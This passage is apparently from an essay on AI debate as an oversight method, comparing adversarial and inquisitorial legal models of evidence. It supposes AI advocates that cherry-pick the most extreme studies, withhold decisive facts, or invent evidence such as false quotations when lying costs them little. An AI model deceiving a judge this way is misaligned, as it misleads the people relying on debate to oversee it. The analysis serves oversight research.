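*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) describes a similar trade-off mathematically. In its model, a neutral investigator averages the evidence, while each opposing party presents only the piece that favours it most. Suppose eight studies estimate a risk at 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10. The investigator gets the average, 3. A judge who sees only the lowest and highest estimates and splits the difference gets 5.5. But the parties usually know more than the investigator, so neither system is always better. An AI advocate could search thousands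 of studies for the most extreme result, which would make splitting the difference even less reliable. A judge would do better to ask how typical each study is.

Hearing opposing advocates is especially useful when one side is hiding something. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, models an arbitrator who can either investigate alone or hear from both parties. In the model, hearing both works better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. An arbitrator can learn from interested parties partly because their silence is informative. If a company could easily produce a document that would clear it, and doesn't, the document probably says something else. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, use experimental data to examine how adversarial and inquisitorial systems decide when hidden facts never come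 out.

The same reasoning could help in an AI debate, but only if the judge knows what evidence an honest advocate should be able to produce, which a layperson often won't. The opponent can help by asking for the missing evidence if it has some indication that the evidence exists. In the story debates, both advocates had read the whole story, so neither could hide a passage from the other. If only one AI had access to the decisive fact, its opponent might not have enough information to ask for it.

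Opposing advocates also restrain each other when they have something to lose by lying. *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, by Emons and Fluet, models parties who incur a cost when they distort evidence in their own favour. Each party distorts it less when both testify than when it testifies alone. Human witnesses can go to prison for lying under oath, lawyers can lose their licences for knowingly presenting false evidence, and an expert caught inventing data may never work again. An AI advocate loses almost nothing by inventing evidence unless its developers penalise it, for instance by making it lose any debate in which it presents a false quotation as genuine.
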